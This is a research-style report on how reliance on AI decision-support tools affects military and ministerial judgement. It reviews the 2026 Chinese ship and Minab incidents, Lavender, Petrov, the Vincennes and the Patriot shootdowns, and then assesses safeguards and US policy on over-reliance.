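Practice also builds reliable intuition only if people find out whether they were right. An analyst who identifies vehicles every day can learn from her mistakes, but few ministers face more than one threatened invasion, so they may have little crisis intuition for a model to erode. Software could even give them more practice by simulating hundreds of crises, as long as they made their own decisions before seeing the model's recommendations.

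### Leaders who bypass their staff

A minister can also ask a model herself. Suppose she asks a chatbot whether sending two battalions to the river would deter a neighbouring country, and it gives her a persuasive yes. The next day she orders her staff to plan the deployment. They might have questioned the idea if she had asked for their advice, but they now have an order to carry out. They don't know that she consulted a chatbot, so they can't ask what she told it or point out what information it lacked.

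Such tools are already available to officials. Erskine and Miller note that the Pentagon's GenAI.mil platform launched with a version of Google's Gemini, and that Scale AI has advertised a military language model for "strategic planners, and decision-makers". Neither fact shows that ministers have used chatbots to bypass their staff in a crisis.

Going around the staff is sometimes reasonable. Leaders have long phoned friends, read newspapers and talked to foreign counterparts, partly because official papers can leave things out. A minister who asks a model before a meeting may bring better questions to it, but the risk is greater if she has already decided what to do.

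### How the institution might change

Erskine and Miller also consider what happens between governments when models replace human judgement. A government that tries to deter another usually assumes that people on the other side will feel fear, show restraint and recognise signals. In the border case, the neighbour's president might pull back one brigade as a quiet offer to calm things down. An experienced diplomat could recognise the gesture, but software might record it only as more military traffic. If the minister relied on the software, she might respond by sending reinforcements.

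Erskine worries that a model can also make a war seem easier to justify. Before using force, a government has to judge whether an attack is coming, whether peaceful options remain, and whether the harm would be proportionate. These judgements are uncertain and open to reasonable disagreement. A single confident prediction may hide that uncertainty and make the decision seem to follow directly from the model's output. Erskine calls this the risk of predicted permissibility.

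With Davis, she argues that a state could also become worse at learning from its mistakes, for four reasons:

- New systems disrupt the chain of command and the reviews that go with it.
- Nobody can fully explain some of the steps that led to a decision.
- Procedures encourage staff to accept the output without checking it.
- Models trained on the past make it harder to imagine doing something different.

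The Chilcot inquiry could question ministers and officials about why Britain went to war in Iraq. A future inquiry could question the minister in the border case, but it might not be able to find out why the model predicted an attack.

A model might also make an inquiry easier in some ways, because a ministry can keep an exact record of what an official asked and what the model answered, whereas people forget conversations or remember them selectively. Erskine and Davis accept that a model's outputs are easy to document, but say they are hard to explain. This limits an inquiry, though people can't always explain their own judgements accurately either.

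Not all of the project's researchers expect AI to make decisions worse. The philosopher Karina Vold thinks it could help commanders visualise a situation, narrow down their options and cope with fatigue. Erskine and Miller consider direct use of AI in decisions to go to war "imminent and inevitable", but that is a forecast, as are most of the institutional effects they describe.

### When the advisers are the problem

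Leaders can ignore good advice even when no model is involved. RUSI's *Missing Intelligence* argues that American intelligence had little influence on the White House's decisions about the 2026 war with Iran, although it was essential for finding targets. Weeks before the strikes, the CIA reportedly warned that hardliners could replace Iran's supreme leader if he were killed. The agency's director reportedly called the options for regime change "farcical". President Trump expected a quick victory and, in RUSI's judgement, followed his gut instinct.

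RUSI thinks this affected how the war was fought as well as the decision to start it. A government that expected Iran to retaliate across the region would probably have put more air defences in the Gulf states first. The account relies heavily on leaks, some of which may have come from officials who wanted to protect their reputations. Even so, it shows why a before-and-after comparison is necessary, because a future leader who cites a model when rejecting her advisers' advice might have rejected it anyway.

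Advisers can also have good reasons to keep quiet. In 2025, a leaked assessment by the Pentagon's Defense Intelligence Agency contradicted the administration's claims about how much damage American strikes had done to Iran's nuclear programme. The agency's director lost his job, apparently more because of the contradiction than the leak. In March 2026, intelligence chiefs testifying to Congress tried to avoid directly contradicting the president. A minister who hears only from advisers in that position may just hear her own opinion repeated.

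Rivalry between agencies can also distort advice. Erskine and Miller quote a Washington insider's complaint about American intelligence agencies: "The N.S.A. won't work with anybody." If the agencies withhold information from each other, a system that combines their reports could give the president a fuller picture than any single agency could.

A model might also produce an explanation the staff have overlooked. The international relations scholars Nicholas Wheeler and Marcus Holmes, who also worked on the project, argue that AI could help leaders see that an opponent may be acting out of fear, and that their own actions may have contributed to that fear. They developed the idea through thought experiments about crises such as Able Archer, so it still needs testing. They also warn that relying too much on data could displace the personal contact through which leaders build trust.

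In the border case, the minister's staff might have removed the option of postponing the next NATO exercise because their general considers it weak. Hopes of promotion don't influence a model's output, so it might include the option if she asks for a full list. But she probably won't see it if the same staff edit the output. She may have to query the model herself to find it, and doing so could lead her to bypass her staff. She would then need to ask them why they left it out. They may have been protecting the general's feelings, or the ambassador may have told them that the neighbour has already rejected the offer.

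## What has happened when wrong or outdated output reached commanders?

Commanders have acted on wrong output, sometimes with deadly results. In other cases they disbelieved it, and one crew shot down an airliner after misreading correct data. There is no well-documented incident in which a commander chose a machine's answer over the advice of a human who disagreed. Evidence on recent cases comes mostly from anonymous officials talking to journalists, because the governments involved have published very little.

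### The Chinese ship

In spring 2026, during the war with Iran, the US military prepared to board a Chinese ship in the Middle East because of a false intelligence report that an analyst had produced with AI. CNN revealed the incident in September in *US military had close call after using AI for false intelligence report* (Lillis and Cohen, 2026). Of the known incidents, this one most closely resembles the border case, because an analyst's warning led armed forces towards a clash with another state.

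Ynetnews' *AI error nearly led US to seize Chinese ship* (2026) gives the sequence:

1. An analyst at Special Operations Command gave a chatbot intelligence about the ship's manifest, the list of its cargo. The information came from the command's Pacific branch in Hawaii.
2. The chatbot combined open sources with secret signals intelligence from government databases. It wrongly identified the cargo as parts for a nuclear weapons programme.
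3. The analyst used AI again to put the finding into the standard format of an intelligence report, then circulated it.
4. The military prepared to intercept the ship. Armed personnel got ready to board, and aircraft took off.
5. Shortly before the operation, officials examined the report more closely. They learned that AI had helped produce it, found the mistake and called off the boarding.

Slashdot's *Fake AI Intelligence Almost Made the US Military Start a War* (2026) quotes CNN's account, in which all four people cited spoke of plans to intercept the ship, but only two said that armed personnel were preparing to board and only two said that aircraft were in the air. One person called the report "entirely false" and said it "almost started a war". The Straits Times' *Flawed AI-linked intel almost led US to board China ship* (2026) reports that the Pentagon did not respond to CNN and that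 Central Command, which runs American operations in the region, did not immediately respond to a request for comment.

CNN could not establish what the ship was carrying, and did not say where it was going. It is also unclear whether the chatbot was a commercial or government product. Raw Story's *US military chaos as AI chatbot 'almost started a war'* (2026) places the analyst in the Pacific branch, whereas Ynetnews says only that the information came from there.

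Nobody has explained publicly how the chatbot went wrong. It might have misread an ambiguous entry in the manifest, since many industrial parts have both civilian and nuclear uses. It might have merged records of two different ships, a matching error that can occur in data fusion. Or it might have invented a detail. An expert in nuclear equipment could have caught a misread entry, but might not have noticed that a record belonged to another ship.

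Keating calls the incident a textbook example of automation bias. That fits the analyst, who apparently passed on the chatbot's answer without checking it properly. It fits the commanders less well, because they seem not to have known that a chatbot was involved until the final check. Schuler (2026), in *AI Error Nearly Triggered U.S. Intercept of Chinese Ship, CNN Reports*, notes that the familiar format apparently made the flawed analysis look like a conventional intelligence product.

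The incident is therefore evidence that wrong output can spread far when it is attributed to a person, but not that commanders trusted a machine more than their staff. Nobody has reported that an adviser objected and was overruled.

An analyst could have made the same mistake without AI. Jacquelyn Schneider, who directs a wargaming programme at Stanford University and used to be an Air Force intelligence officer, told Keating that bad intelligence officers have always failed to question where their data came from. She thinks AI makes it easier to feel confident in an assessment and harder to see its sources. CNN's story concerns one false report out of an unknown number, so it can't show whether AI also makes false reports more common. The military would have to compare the error rates of reports written with and without AI to find out.

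The claim that the report almost started a war is one person's judgement. China might have responded to a boarding by protesting diplomatically, seizing an American ship or using force. Even a diplomatic protest would have been a serious consequence of a mistake about cargo, and the United States could not have undone the boarding after finding nothing.

Keating notes that CNN did not establish exactly how the error came to light. The last-minute check may have been routine, with planners always tracing the intelligence before a boarding, in which case a safeguard worked, though very late. Or the military may have been lucky that one official happened to be curious.

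### The school in Minab

On the morning of 28 February 2026, the first day of the American and Israeli war on Iran, missiles hit the Shajareh Tayyebeh elementary school in the southern city of Minab. Airwars (2026), a group that records civilian casualties, identified at least 157 people killed, 123 of them children. Iranian state media had reported that 168 children and 14 adults were killed.

A UN fact-finding mission also counted 157 dead. It concluded that an American airstrike had hit the school with two cruise missiles, and found reasonable grounds to believe this was a war crime, according to EconoTimes' *Petraeus Says He Believes Human Made Final Call in AI-Assisted Minab Strike* (2026). The US government has said only that the attack "correlated" with American strikes on a base of the Islamic Revolutionary Guard Corps, part of Iran's armed forces.

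The New Arab's *US ignored intelligence warnings before deadly Minab school strike, report reveals* (2026) describes satellite images that show the school and the base sharing a compound in 2013, and a fence between them and a separate entrance for the school in 2016. American targeting records still listed the school as a military site.

One analyst noticed the changes and flagged them in a digital intelligence tool in 2019, according to a Los Angeles Times report summarised in The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets*. But the tool had no link to the official target database, so the note never reached commanders. People reviewed the building several times without updating the database, which dates from the 1980s and still relies heavily on manual entry. Its automated replacement is years behind schedule.

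CNN's sources said commanders did have a more general warning, since the Pentagon's target-development platform displayed alerts to re-verify old intelligence. Cohen, in *US military hasn’t conducted standard review of intelligence tied to strike*, reports that senior commanders bypassed these warnings and approved the strikes. Two of his sources said the commanders did so for "expediency" as they rushed to provide targets at the start of the war, and that this contributed directly to the strike on the school.

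According to EconoTimes, people involved in the Pentagon's internal review told Bloomberg that military records still labelled the school as a Revolutionary Guard facility, and that Maven, the American targeting platform, then listed it among its recommended targets for the first day. They said some Central Command staff trusted Maven's recommendations too much. Specialists in preventing civilian harm did not assess the site, which Bloomberg linked to staff cuts and decisions about the team's role.

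Albergotti (2026), in *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike*, disputes the emphasis on AI. His sources, who included former military officials, said the compound was probably a deliberate target, meaning one that people selected in advance from intelligence and satellite images. It had probably been on an American list that staff compiled over decades. Human analysts either missed public information about the school or failed to add it to the database. A Reuters search found the school even in Iranian business listings.

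Albergotti argues that AI would probably not have made this mistake, because it can compare more images and search more sources than people can. That is plausible, but only if people use it to check for outdated records, and Bloomberg's sources described Maven working from the old label.

In both accounts, the record was wrong before Maven used it, and people were responsible for keeping it up to date. They differ over what happened next. If staff accepted the site because Maven recommended it, they were over-relying on the software, but if they accepted it because it had been on an official list for years, they might have struck it without Maven. Bloomberg's sources took part in the internal review, which gives their claim about over-confidence some weight, but there is no public record of what the staff who approved this target looked at.

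The commanders reportedly acted on a software-generated target recommendation but bypassed software alerts that the data behind it might be out of date. A shortage of time explains both choices better than a general faith in software. They never received the note from the analyst who had noticed the changes at the school, so they did not overrule the analyst.

Accounts of the language model's role also differ. The Decoder, citing earlier reports, writes that Anthropic's Claude, running inside Maven, suggested roughly 1,000 targets on the first day. Albergotti writes that Claude scanned and summarised documents, and that such models could not yet make targeting decisions. Neither account shows what, if anything, Claude produced about the school.

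### An inquiry without published findings

The Pentagon's inquiry could answer some of these questions. OPB's *Pentagon probe points to U.S. missile hitting Iranian school* (2026) reported in March that the military had opened a formal investigation after a preliminary assessment found the United States at fault. The investigating officer, a general from outside Central Command, submitted an initial report in April, according to members of Congress, and Central Command then held on to it.

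Cohen reports that the military had also not ordered the standard post-strike review, in which analysts examine all the relevant imagery and intelligence. One of his sources said the Pentagon was "in damage control" and did not want a repeat of 2025, when such a review contradicted the president's claims about Iran's nuclear sites. A US official instead told Cohen that the formal investigation was meant to replace the standard review, and that it took longer because the failures went back years and involved several layers of possible mistakes.

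Associated Press (2026) reported that, more than 120 days after the strike, the administration had not directly accepted blame. President Trump said he did not think there could be "a conclusive report". In October Bloomberg reported that senior officials planned to delay publication until after the midterm elections, and by 23 October the Pentagon had not announced a date.

According to Military Times, a central question in the inquiries is whether a human verified the accuracy of the target. David Petraeus, a retired American general, said in October that he believed a person had made the final decision. Even if he is right, that person could have approved the strike without checking that the building was still a military site. It is also unclear whether anyone used target vetting, the military's optional process for checking the intelligence behind a target. A former senior intelligence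 official told the Los Angeles Times that skipping vetting on the first day of a campaign would be unthinkable.

### More AI checking

Central Command responded to Minab by using more AI. It made dozens of changes to Maven with the Pentagon's Maven office and Palantir, which makes the software, according to Bloomberg reporting summarised in The Yeshiva World's *TARGETING OVERHAUL* (2026). The software can now reassess the intelligence behind a target, flag inconsistencies and help analysts judge whether a building is used for military or civilian purposes. Central Command also added more open-source information and strengthened its procedures for updating planned targets before a strike.

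These changes address a cause of the disaster. Software is well suited to detecting that an image is seven years old, or that a map now shows a school. But Maven still cannot correct the military's authoritative databases. If nobody updates the original record, another tool that draws on it could repeat the error.

New flags also help only if staff have time to act on them. Commanders reportedly bypassed warnings about old data before the Minab strike, and they could bypass Maven's flags too in a similar rush.

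Albergotti compares military AI with self-driving cars, which he says have fewer fatal accidents than human drivers but attract more attention when they crash. He also recognises that the comparison is limited, because software increases the number of strikes. If software let planners choose 1,000 targets a day instead of 100 and halved their error rate from 2 per cent to 1 per cent, the number of wrong targets would still rise from two a day to ten.

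### Lavender in Gaza

The Israeli outlet *+972 Magazine*, whose findings Keating summarises, reported that early in the Gaza war, Israeli personnel often acted as a "rubber stamp" for Lavender, a system that marks individuals as suspected militants. They reportedly approved many of its recommendations with very little checking, despite evidence that it was wrong as much as 10 per cent of the time.

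The magazine's April 2024 investigation drew on interviews with six Israeli intelligence officers, who said Lavender had marked as many as 37,000 Palestinians as suspects. Some said they spent about 20 seconds on each person before authorising a strike, mainly to confirm that the target was a man. That check could catch a woman marked by mistake, but not a male police officer or aid worker.

The Israeli military rejected this account, saying it did not use an AI system to identify militants or predict whether someone was one. It described Lavender as a database for cross-referencing intelligence sources and said its rules required analysts to examine each target independently.

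Both sides could be partly right, because a rule requiring an independent examination does not guarantee that busy officers carry one out. The military's records could show which account is closer to the truth. If 10 per cent of the names were wrong, careful analysts should have rejected roughly one name in ten, so a rejection rate near zero would suggest that they were approving names without checking them properly. The officers said the 10 per cent figure came from a check of several hundred names, but the military has not published that check.

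Lavender is also the only case here in which someone said directly that they trusted a machine more than a person. One officer told the Guardian that they had more faith in a "statistical mechanism" than in a soldier grieving for friends lost in the attack of 7 October 2023. The comparison was only with soldiers in that position, and the preference might have been reasonable if grief made them less accurate than the system. The statement doesn't show that officers rejected a human adviser's objection to a particular name.

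The magazine's sources said that commanders allowed strikes expected to kill 15 or 20 civilians for each junior militant, which the military disputed. If the sources are right, the system would have contributed to many civilian deaths even if it had never misidentified anyone, because commanders had decided to accept those deaths.

### Petrov's false alarm

The software in the older cases followed fixed rules and did not learn from data. On 26 September 1983, a Soviet satellite system reported that the United States had launched one nuclear missile, then four more. Stanislav Petrov, the duty officer, judged the warning a false alarm and reported a malfunction instead of an attack. The satellites had apparently mistaken sunlight on high clouds for missile launches.

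Petrov later said he doubted the warning because a real American attack would probably involve hundreds of missiles, not five. He also said that the system was new and that ground radars had not confirmed the launches. A warning analyst in the border case could similarly check the warning against other information by asking why the tanks had arrived without blood supplies.

Much of the story comes from Petrov himself. He did not control the Soviet missiles, and his superiors might have waited for radar confirmation even if he had reported an attack. He also said he had been far from certain, and an officer with less technical knowledge might have passed the alarm on.

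### The USS *Vincennes*

Five years later, an American crew had correct data but misjudged the situation and acted on that mistake. On 3 July 1988, the cruiser USS *Vincennes* was fighting Iranian gunboats in the Strait of Hormuz when Iran Air Flight 655 took off from a joint civilian and military airport. The crew shot the airliner down about seven minutes later, killing all 290 people on board.

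The ship's Aegis combat system recorded the aircraft climbing, but several crew members reported that it was descending towards the ship, as an attacking fighter might. A sailor had also linked it to an identification code that Iranian F-14 fighters used. The code may have come from a military aircraft still on the ground, because he had left his equipment pointing at the airport.

The US Navy's investigation, led by Rear Admiral William Fogarty, suggested that stress had led crew members to unconsciously distort the data to fit the attack they expected, so they probably did not see the correct altitude and decide that the computer was wrong. If they had trusted the system's data more, or read it out accurately, they might have held fire. Training the crew only to doubt machines would not have helped.

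An officer also warned the captain that the aircraft might be a commercial airliner. The captain acknowledged this but fired a few minutes later. He overruled the officer because of what other people were telling him, not because the machine's output contradicted the warning.

### The Patriot shootdowns

In the 2003 Iraq war, American Patriot air-defence batteries shot down two friendly aircraft. On 23 March, a battery shot down a British Tornado returning to its base in Kuwait, killing both crew. The software had classified the aircraft as a missile that homes in on radars. On 2 April, another battery shot down an American F/A-18, killing the pilot, after the system misclassified the aircraft as a ballistic missile.

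The British inquiry found that the Tornado met the software's criteria for a hostile missile and that those criteria were too broad. The Tornado did not respond to the electronic signal used to identify friendly aircraft, probably because its equipment had failed. The battery's communications were incomplete, so its crew could not easily get a second opinion from headquarters. They had about a minute to act and believed they were defending themselves.

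These are the clearest cases of people following wrong machine output. A review by the Defense Science Board, which advises the Pentagon, found that Patriots operated largely automatically and that the army had trained crews to trust the software. The crews were therefore partly doing what they had been trained to do. Nobody has reported that a human adviser told either crew to hold fire.

The shootdowns also illustrate the base-rate problem. Coalition aircraft flew about 41,000 sorties during the campaign, so the two losses amount to roughly one for every 20,000 flights. But the Patriots engaged only nine Iraqi missiles, so two of their eleven engagements, or 18 per cent, were against friendly aircraft. A very small chance of misidentifying each flight still produced a large share of false targets, because friendly flights far outnumbered enemy missiles.

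### Which errors occurred in which case?

| Case | Was the output wrong? | Did people follow it? | Did they overrule a human adviser? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chinese ship, 2026 | Yes, according to CNN's sources | Yes, until a late check | No report of this |
| Minab, 2026 | Yes, because the record was outdated | Yes, and they bypassed warnings about old data | No report of this; an analyst's note never reached them |
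| Lavender, from 2023 | Reportedly for up to 10% of names | Reportedly, with little checking; the military disputes this | No report of this |
| Petrov, 1983 | Yes | No | No |
| *Vincennes*, 1988 | The altitude data were right | No, the crew misreported them | Yes, but in favour of other people's reports |
| Patriot, 2003 | Yes | Yes | No report of this |

The table can't show how often these errors happen. Incidents become public when many people die or someone leaks a story. Few journalists will hear about a commander who rightly followed software over a mistaken adviser, or about a false alarm that an analyst quickly dismissed. Cases in which an adviser objected and was overruled may also stay secret, particularly if the operation did no visible harm.

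The cases also differ in the kind of decision involved. The Patriot crews had about a minute to decide, so their task was closer to the aircraft-recognition experiments than to a cabinet meeting. Staff preparing for the Iran war had days to review more than a thousand targets. The Chinese ship is the only case in which an intelligence report prompted an unplanned operation that risked a new conflict, but no source has described what any minister knew.

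### Is the operator the right person to blame?

Jeffrey Ding, a political scientist at George Washington University, argues that procurement and software design explain accidents like these better than operator bias does. Long before a crisis, the people who buy and build a system decide what its screens show, how it classifies an aircraft and whether complaints from users lead to repairs. Those choices may already have made a particular mistake very likely when an operator has only a minute to decide.

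The large displays on the *Vincennes* did not show altitude, so crew members had to read it from a smaller screen, which did not show whether the number was rising or falling. To work that out, they had to compare successive readings in their heads during a battle. The system had also changed the airliner's track number and given the old one to another aircraft, so someone who asked about the old number could have received accurate information about that other aircraft instead.

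The Patriot case also supports Ding's argument. John Hawley, a psychologist who studied the system for the US Army, wrote that tests before the war had already revealed problems with how it classified aircraft. A battery's crew could not fix those problems themselves. At Minab, the analyst who noticed the changes apparently used a tool that could not pass them to the target database. Training commanders to be more sceptical would not have connected the tool to the database.

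Design explains less about the other decisions at Minab. If CNN's sources are right, the software warned commanders that the data were old, and they chose not to act on the warning. In the Chinese ship case, someone could have asked the analyst for the sources behind the claim before the aircraft took off. Petrov overcame a serious fault in the Soviet system by reasoning about it.

Design and bias can also act together. A screen that presents one label as certain and hides the evidence encourages people to accept the label. If a battery classifies the aircraft correctly, the crew's trust in it does not lead to an error. Investigators would need to compare different crews using the same system, and the same crews before and after a software change, to separate the two explanations. The public record of these accidents contains few such comparisons.

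## Which safeguards and rules are meant to prevent over-reliance, and do they work?

Several safeguards reduce over-reliance in controlled studies, but nearly all of those studies tested civilians, such as doctors, pilots, students and people recruited online. The rules are less developed. The main American directive covers weapons but not software that only gives advice, and the international texts that mention automation bias don't require anyone to measure it.

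### Recording a view before seeing the machine's

In the border case, the duty analyst could write "15 per cent chance of an attack, because the blood supplies are missing" before she opens the model's forecast. If the forecast turns out to be 60 per cent, she has to explain the difference. If she sees the forecast first, she may settle on 50 per cent without noticing how much it influenced her estimate.

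In *Who Goes First?* (Fogliato, Chappidi and colleagues, 2022), 19 veterinary radiologists read X-rays with the help of an AI tool. Those who recorded a provisional answer before seeing the AI's agreed with it less often, whether it was right or wrong, so this step reduced the AI's influence without making them better at telling good advice from bad. They were also less likely to want a colleague's opinion when they disagreed with the AI. Recording an answer first did not slow them down.

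Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021) reported a more encouraging result in *To Trust or to Think*. They gave 199 people AI advice about replacing ingredients in meals. Some had to answer before seeing the advice, some had to wait for it, and some saw it only if they asked. These groups accepted wrong advice less often than people who simply received the advice with an explanation. But participants gave the lowest ratings to the designs that helped them most, so a busy headquarters might well drop such safeguards.

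Recording a forecast before seeing the software's takes only a few minutes for an analyst who would have assessed the evidence anyway. It makes her more cautious, and the ministry can later compare her forecasts with the software's to learn which deserves more weight. If a minister's three advisers all recorded their views before consulting the same model, she would also see whether they had agreed before it could influence them. But recording a forecast first does harm where the software is much better than the analyst, because it encourages her to keep a worse answer.

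### Showing sources, dates and uncertainty

In *Supporting Trust Calibration and the Effective Use of Decision Aids*, McGuirl and Sarter (2006) had thirty flight instructors fly simulated approaches with a system that advised them on ice building up on the aircraft. Half of them knew only how reliable the system was overall, while the other half also saw how confident it was at each moment. Those who saw its confidence stalled less often and were more likely to reverse their first response when it wasn't working.

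The pilots could feel within seconds whether the advice had worked, but a minister who moves battalions may never find out. Confidence figures can also mislead, since an object detector can be highly confident that an inflatable tank is real. Even an accurate figure may not improve the decision. In experiments by Zhang, Liao and Bellamy (2020), confidence scores helped people adjust their trust in a model but did not improve their decisions, apparently because people knew little that the model didn't. A minister who reads "60 per cent, low confidence" knows to be careful, but she still needs other information to decide what to believe.

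Dates and sources are easier to show and act on. A label saying that AI had produced the report on the Chinese ship might have prompted someone to check it before aircraft took off. But labels are easy to ignore, and the commanders at Minab reportedly ignored warnings about old intelligence. A stricter design would block an item until someone reconfirmed it. If 200 of 1,000 targets relied on old records and each took 15 minutes to confirm, the checks would take 50 hours of staff time. A commander would have to find those hours or strike fewer targets that day.

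### Why explanations can make things worse

Explaining an AI's answer, the obvious way to help people check it, can make them more likely to accept it whether or not it is correct. Bansal, Wu and colleagues (2021) found this in *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?*, where people judged the sentiment of reviews and answered law-school admission questions with an AI's help.

In a larger study, explaining a biased model's answers did little to protect clinicians from its errors. Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues (2023), in *Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients*, gave 457 clinicians descriptions of patients with breathing trouble. Without AI, they made the right diagnosis 73 per cent of the time. A deliberately biased model reduced that by 11.3 percentage points. When the model also highlighted the parts of the chest X-ray behind its answer, accuracy fell by 9.1 points,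 and the difference between the two falls could be due to chance. The highlighted areas should have revealed the bias, but most clinicians seem not to have used them to detect it.

Explanations mislead partly because people judge whether the reasons sound plausible, which is easier than judging whether the answer is true. In the border case, a model's explanation for predicting an attack might list tanks at the railhead, fuel trucks nearby and heavy radio traffic at headquarters. All three details are correct, but they fit an exercise equally well. A more useful explanation would list the evidence that distinguishes an attack from an exercise, starting with the missing blood supplies.

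Language models add to the risk of over-reliance because they can argue fluently for almost any conclusion. CSET warns that they can make users more likely to accept wrong recommendations.

Explanations can reduce over-reliance when they make an AI's advice quick to check. Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues (2023) had people solve mazes with an AI's advice, and found that explanations reduced over-reliance when the maze was hard and they made errors easy to spot. By that standard, a link to the photograph with a box around each tank is a good explanation, since an analyst can count the boxes, but a paragraph about the president's intentions is a poor one, since checking it takes as long as redoing the analysis.

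### A second source that could disagree

On 9 November 1979, screens at the American air-defence headquarters in Colorado showed a massive Soviet missile attack. Officers checked the satellites and radars directly, saw no missiles and stood the forces down within minutes. A training scenario had got into the live warning system. The check worked because the sensors did not depend on the computer that displayed the false attack.

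A second person looking at the same screen gives much less protection. *Automation Bias and Errors: Are Crews Better Than Individuals?* (Skitka, Mosier and colleagues, 2000) compared two-person crews with people working alone in a flight simulation. The crews were just as likely to follow a wrong instruction from the automation or miss a problem it hadn't flagged, even though other instruments showed the correct information. An organisation that requires two signatures may therefore gain no new information from the second.

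The minister's second source could be an ambassador's conversation at the neighbour's foreign ministry, or a radar image taken after the satellite photograph. Someone must first check that the ambassador isn't repeating a news story that was also among the model's inputs.

The delay ranges from minutes to days. A ministry that expects an invasion within hours still has time to make a telephone call, but a Patriot crew with one minute to act must rely on whichever second sensor the designers connected beforehand.

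### A dissenter who hasn't seen the answer

A ministry can assign someone to argue against the prevailing view, as British doctrine on red teaming already recommends. When a model is in use, that person would receive the raw reports but not the model's forecast. Otherwise, if the forecast is 60 per cent, the dissenter may start from that figure like everyone else and argue for 50.

Controlled research on group decisions partly supports appointing someone to argue against the system's advice. Nemeth, Brown and Rogers (2001), in *Devil's Advocate Versus Authentic Dissent*, found that groups came up with more and better ideas when a member really disagreed than when someone played the part. The other members know that a role-player doesn't mean the objections, and hearing them can make the group feel thorough without changing anyone's mind. If the system reads an army's exercise as preparation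 for an attack, an analyst who doubts this because the army holds the same exercise every autumn would therefore be a better choice than a colleague picked from a rota.

Nobody seems to have run a military experiment in which some planning teams have a dissenter without access to the model and others don't, though it would not be expensive. In a crisis lasting several days, the dissenter could work alongside the other staff, so the arrangement would mainly take one experienced person's time, and perhaps an hour of the minister's. The dissenter will sometimes be wrong, because the model may have found something real that nobody would see in the raw reports.

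### Practising on planted errors

People who have never seen a system fail have little reason to check it. Bahner, Hüper and Manzey (2008), in *Misuse of Automated Decision Aids*, trained 24 engineering students to run a simulated process plant with a system that diagnosed faults. During training, some students experienced wrong diagnoses, while others were only told that these could happen. Those who had experienced them checked the system's later advice more thoroughly, but most still did not check everything they should have, and the experience did not reliably stop them from following a wrong diagnosis.

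In the flight simulation by Skitka and colleagues, training people about automation bias reduced how often they followed wrong instructions, but not how often they missed problems the automation had failed to flag. The second kind of error would matter most to a ministry if its software failed to warn of a surprise attack. Planted errors should therefore include missing alerts as well as false ones.

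Training also wears off if real errors are rare. In an experiment by Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner (2005), volunteers searching images for tools missed 7 per cent of them when half the images contained one, but 30 per cent when one image in a hundred did. Airports deal with this by adding pictures of weapons to X-rays of real luggage and telling the screener afterwards. A warning cell could similarly insert false vehicle counts and tell its analysts afterwards.

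Unlike most other safeguards, planting errors would also give the ministry a measurement of how often analysts catch them. The estimate is imprecise unless many errors are planted. An analyst who catches 8 out of 10 might have a true catch rate between about 44 and 97 per cent. If a department catches 80 out of 100, the range narrows to between about 71 and 87 per cent.

The 1979 alarm shows the danger of mixing practice with live work. If a planted report of 60 extra tanks reached the minister, the safeguard would cause the accident it was meant to prevent. Software would have to give each planted item a mark that users can't see, and remove the item before anyone outside the cell could act on it.

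### Keeping a system to what it was tested for

A tool can perform worse outside the conditions in which its developer tested it, as a case from medicine shows. Wong, Otles and colleagues (2021) studied a widely used sepsis-prediction program at one American university hospital system. The program raised alerts for 18 per cent of all hospital patients, yet missed two thirds of those who developed sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. It performed substantially worse than its developer had reported.

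CSET recommends that commanders decide when, where and in what context staff may use a decision-support system. Operators of systems involved in lethal operations would have to pass an exam, and units would need regular certification, much as pilots do. A local officer would record the system's faults and the users' mistakes. The recommendations are sensible, but CSET presents no trial showing that units that follow them make fewer errors.

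The limit can apply to a task as well as a place. The ministry in the border case might let the software count tanks, having tested it on thousands of images, but not forecast what the president intends. Users could then follow a rule instead of judging the software's competence during a crisis.

Strictly limiting a system to the conditions it was tested in would make it unavailable when people want it most, because a serious crisis rarely resembles those conditions. In Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Congress Wants Controls on How AI is Used for Targeting and Planning*, Bill Bender, a retired general and former chief information officer of the US Air Force, favours legislative oversight but thinks it will be hard to loosen restrictions quickly enough as the technology improves. A limit written for last year's model could keep staff from using a much better one, so each limit needs a deadline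 for retesting the system.

### Why the American directive leaves out advice

Department of Defense Directive 3000.09, last updated in January 2023, is the main American policy on autonomy in weapons. It requires designs that let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". It classifies weapons by what they do after someone activates them. It covers both autonomous weapons and semi-autonomous ones, which engage only targets that an operator has selected.

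When software only recommends a target or a plan, a person reads the recommendation and gives the order, so the directive presumes that the judgement is human. Rosen and Anderson-Samways, writing for the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, call this presumption flawed. They argue that the system has already shaped the decision before the person gets involved, by choosing what to show and in what order.

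They propose four remedies:

1. Extend the directive to decision support. The Pentagon would name one accountable person for each engagement, require operators to review every AI-generated target carefully at each stage, keep readable records of the system's reasoning, and make lawyers review the software as a means of warfare.
2. Pay for more testing, protection against tampering, and trials in realistic simulations, including ones with time pressure and a risk of escalation.
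3. Buy only systems that resist manipulation and whose behaviour staff can monitor.
4. Train operators, commanders and technicians to recognise how such systems fail.

The requirement to review every target would be hardest to meet on busy days, when people are also most likely to skip it. At the pace of the first day of the Iran war, a 30-minute review of each of 1,000 targets would take 500 hours, or full eight-hour shifts for about 63 people. Requiring reviews at several stages would raise that number. The Pentagon could hire the reviewers or accept fewer strikes, but a rule that provides for neither is likely to lead to quick approvals that are recorded as reviews.

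The reasoning records would help an inquiry afterwards, but showing them to the operator at the time could increase misplaced trust, as other explanations do. The first remedy covers lethal force and the choice of targets, so in the border case, a forecast that leads a minister to send two battalions to the river would probably fall outside it, even though that decision could start a war.

### What Congress has passed, and what it might

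The defence authorisation act for 2026, now law, addresses over-reliance indirectly. Its section 1533 creates a team under the Pentagon's chief AI officer to write a standard framework for assessing and approving AI models, according to GovWin IQ's *Which AI Provisions Made it into the Final FY 2026 NDAA?* AI Law Wiki's *NDAA FY2026 AI Provisions* lists another section, which requires the Pentagon to tell Congress when it waives Directive 3000.09. That helps little with decision-support systems, because the directive doesn't apply to them and they need no waiver. A Pentagon steering committee on advanced AI must also propose guardrails to "maintain appropriate human decision-making", according to the Institute for Law & AI.

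The bills for 2027 go further. The House Armed Services Committee's version would have the Pentagon write guidelines for AI systems that "support, recommend, or materially influence operational decisions associated with the employment of force", including operational planning as well as the choice of targets and weapons. This would close most of the gap that Rosen and Anderson-Samways describe. Bryan Clark of the Hudson Institute, a Washington think tank, told Air & Space Forces Magazine that it would be a "big change".

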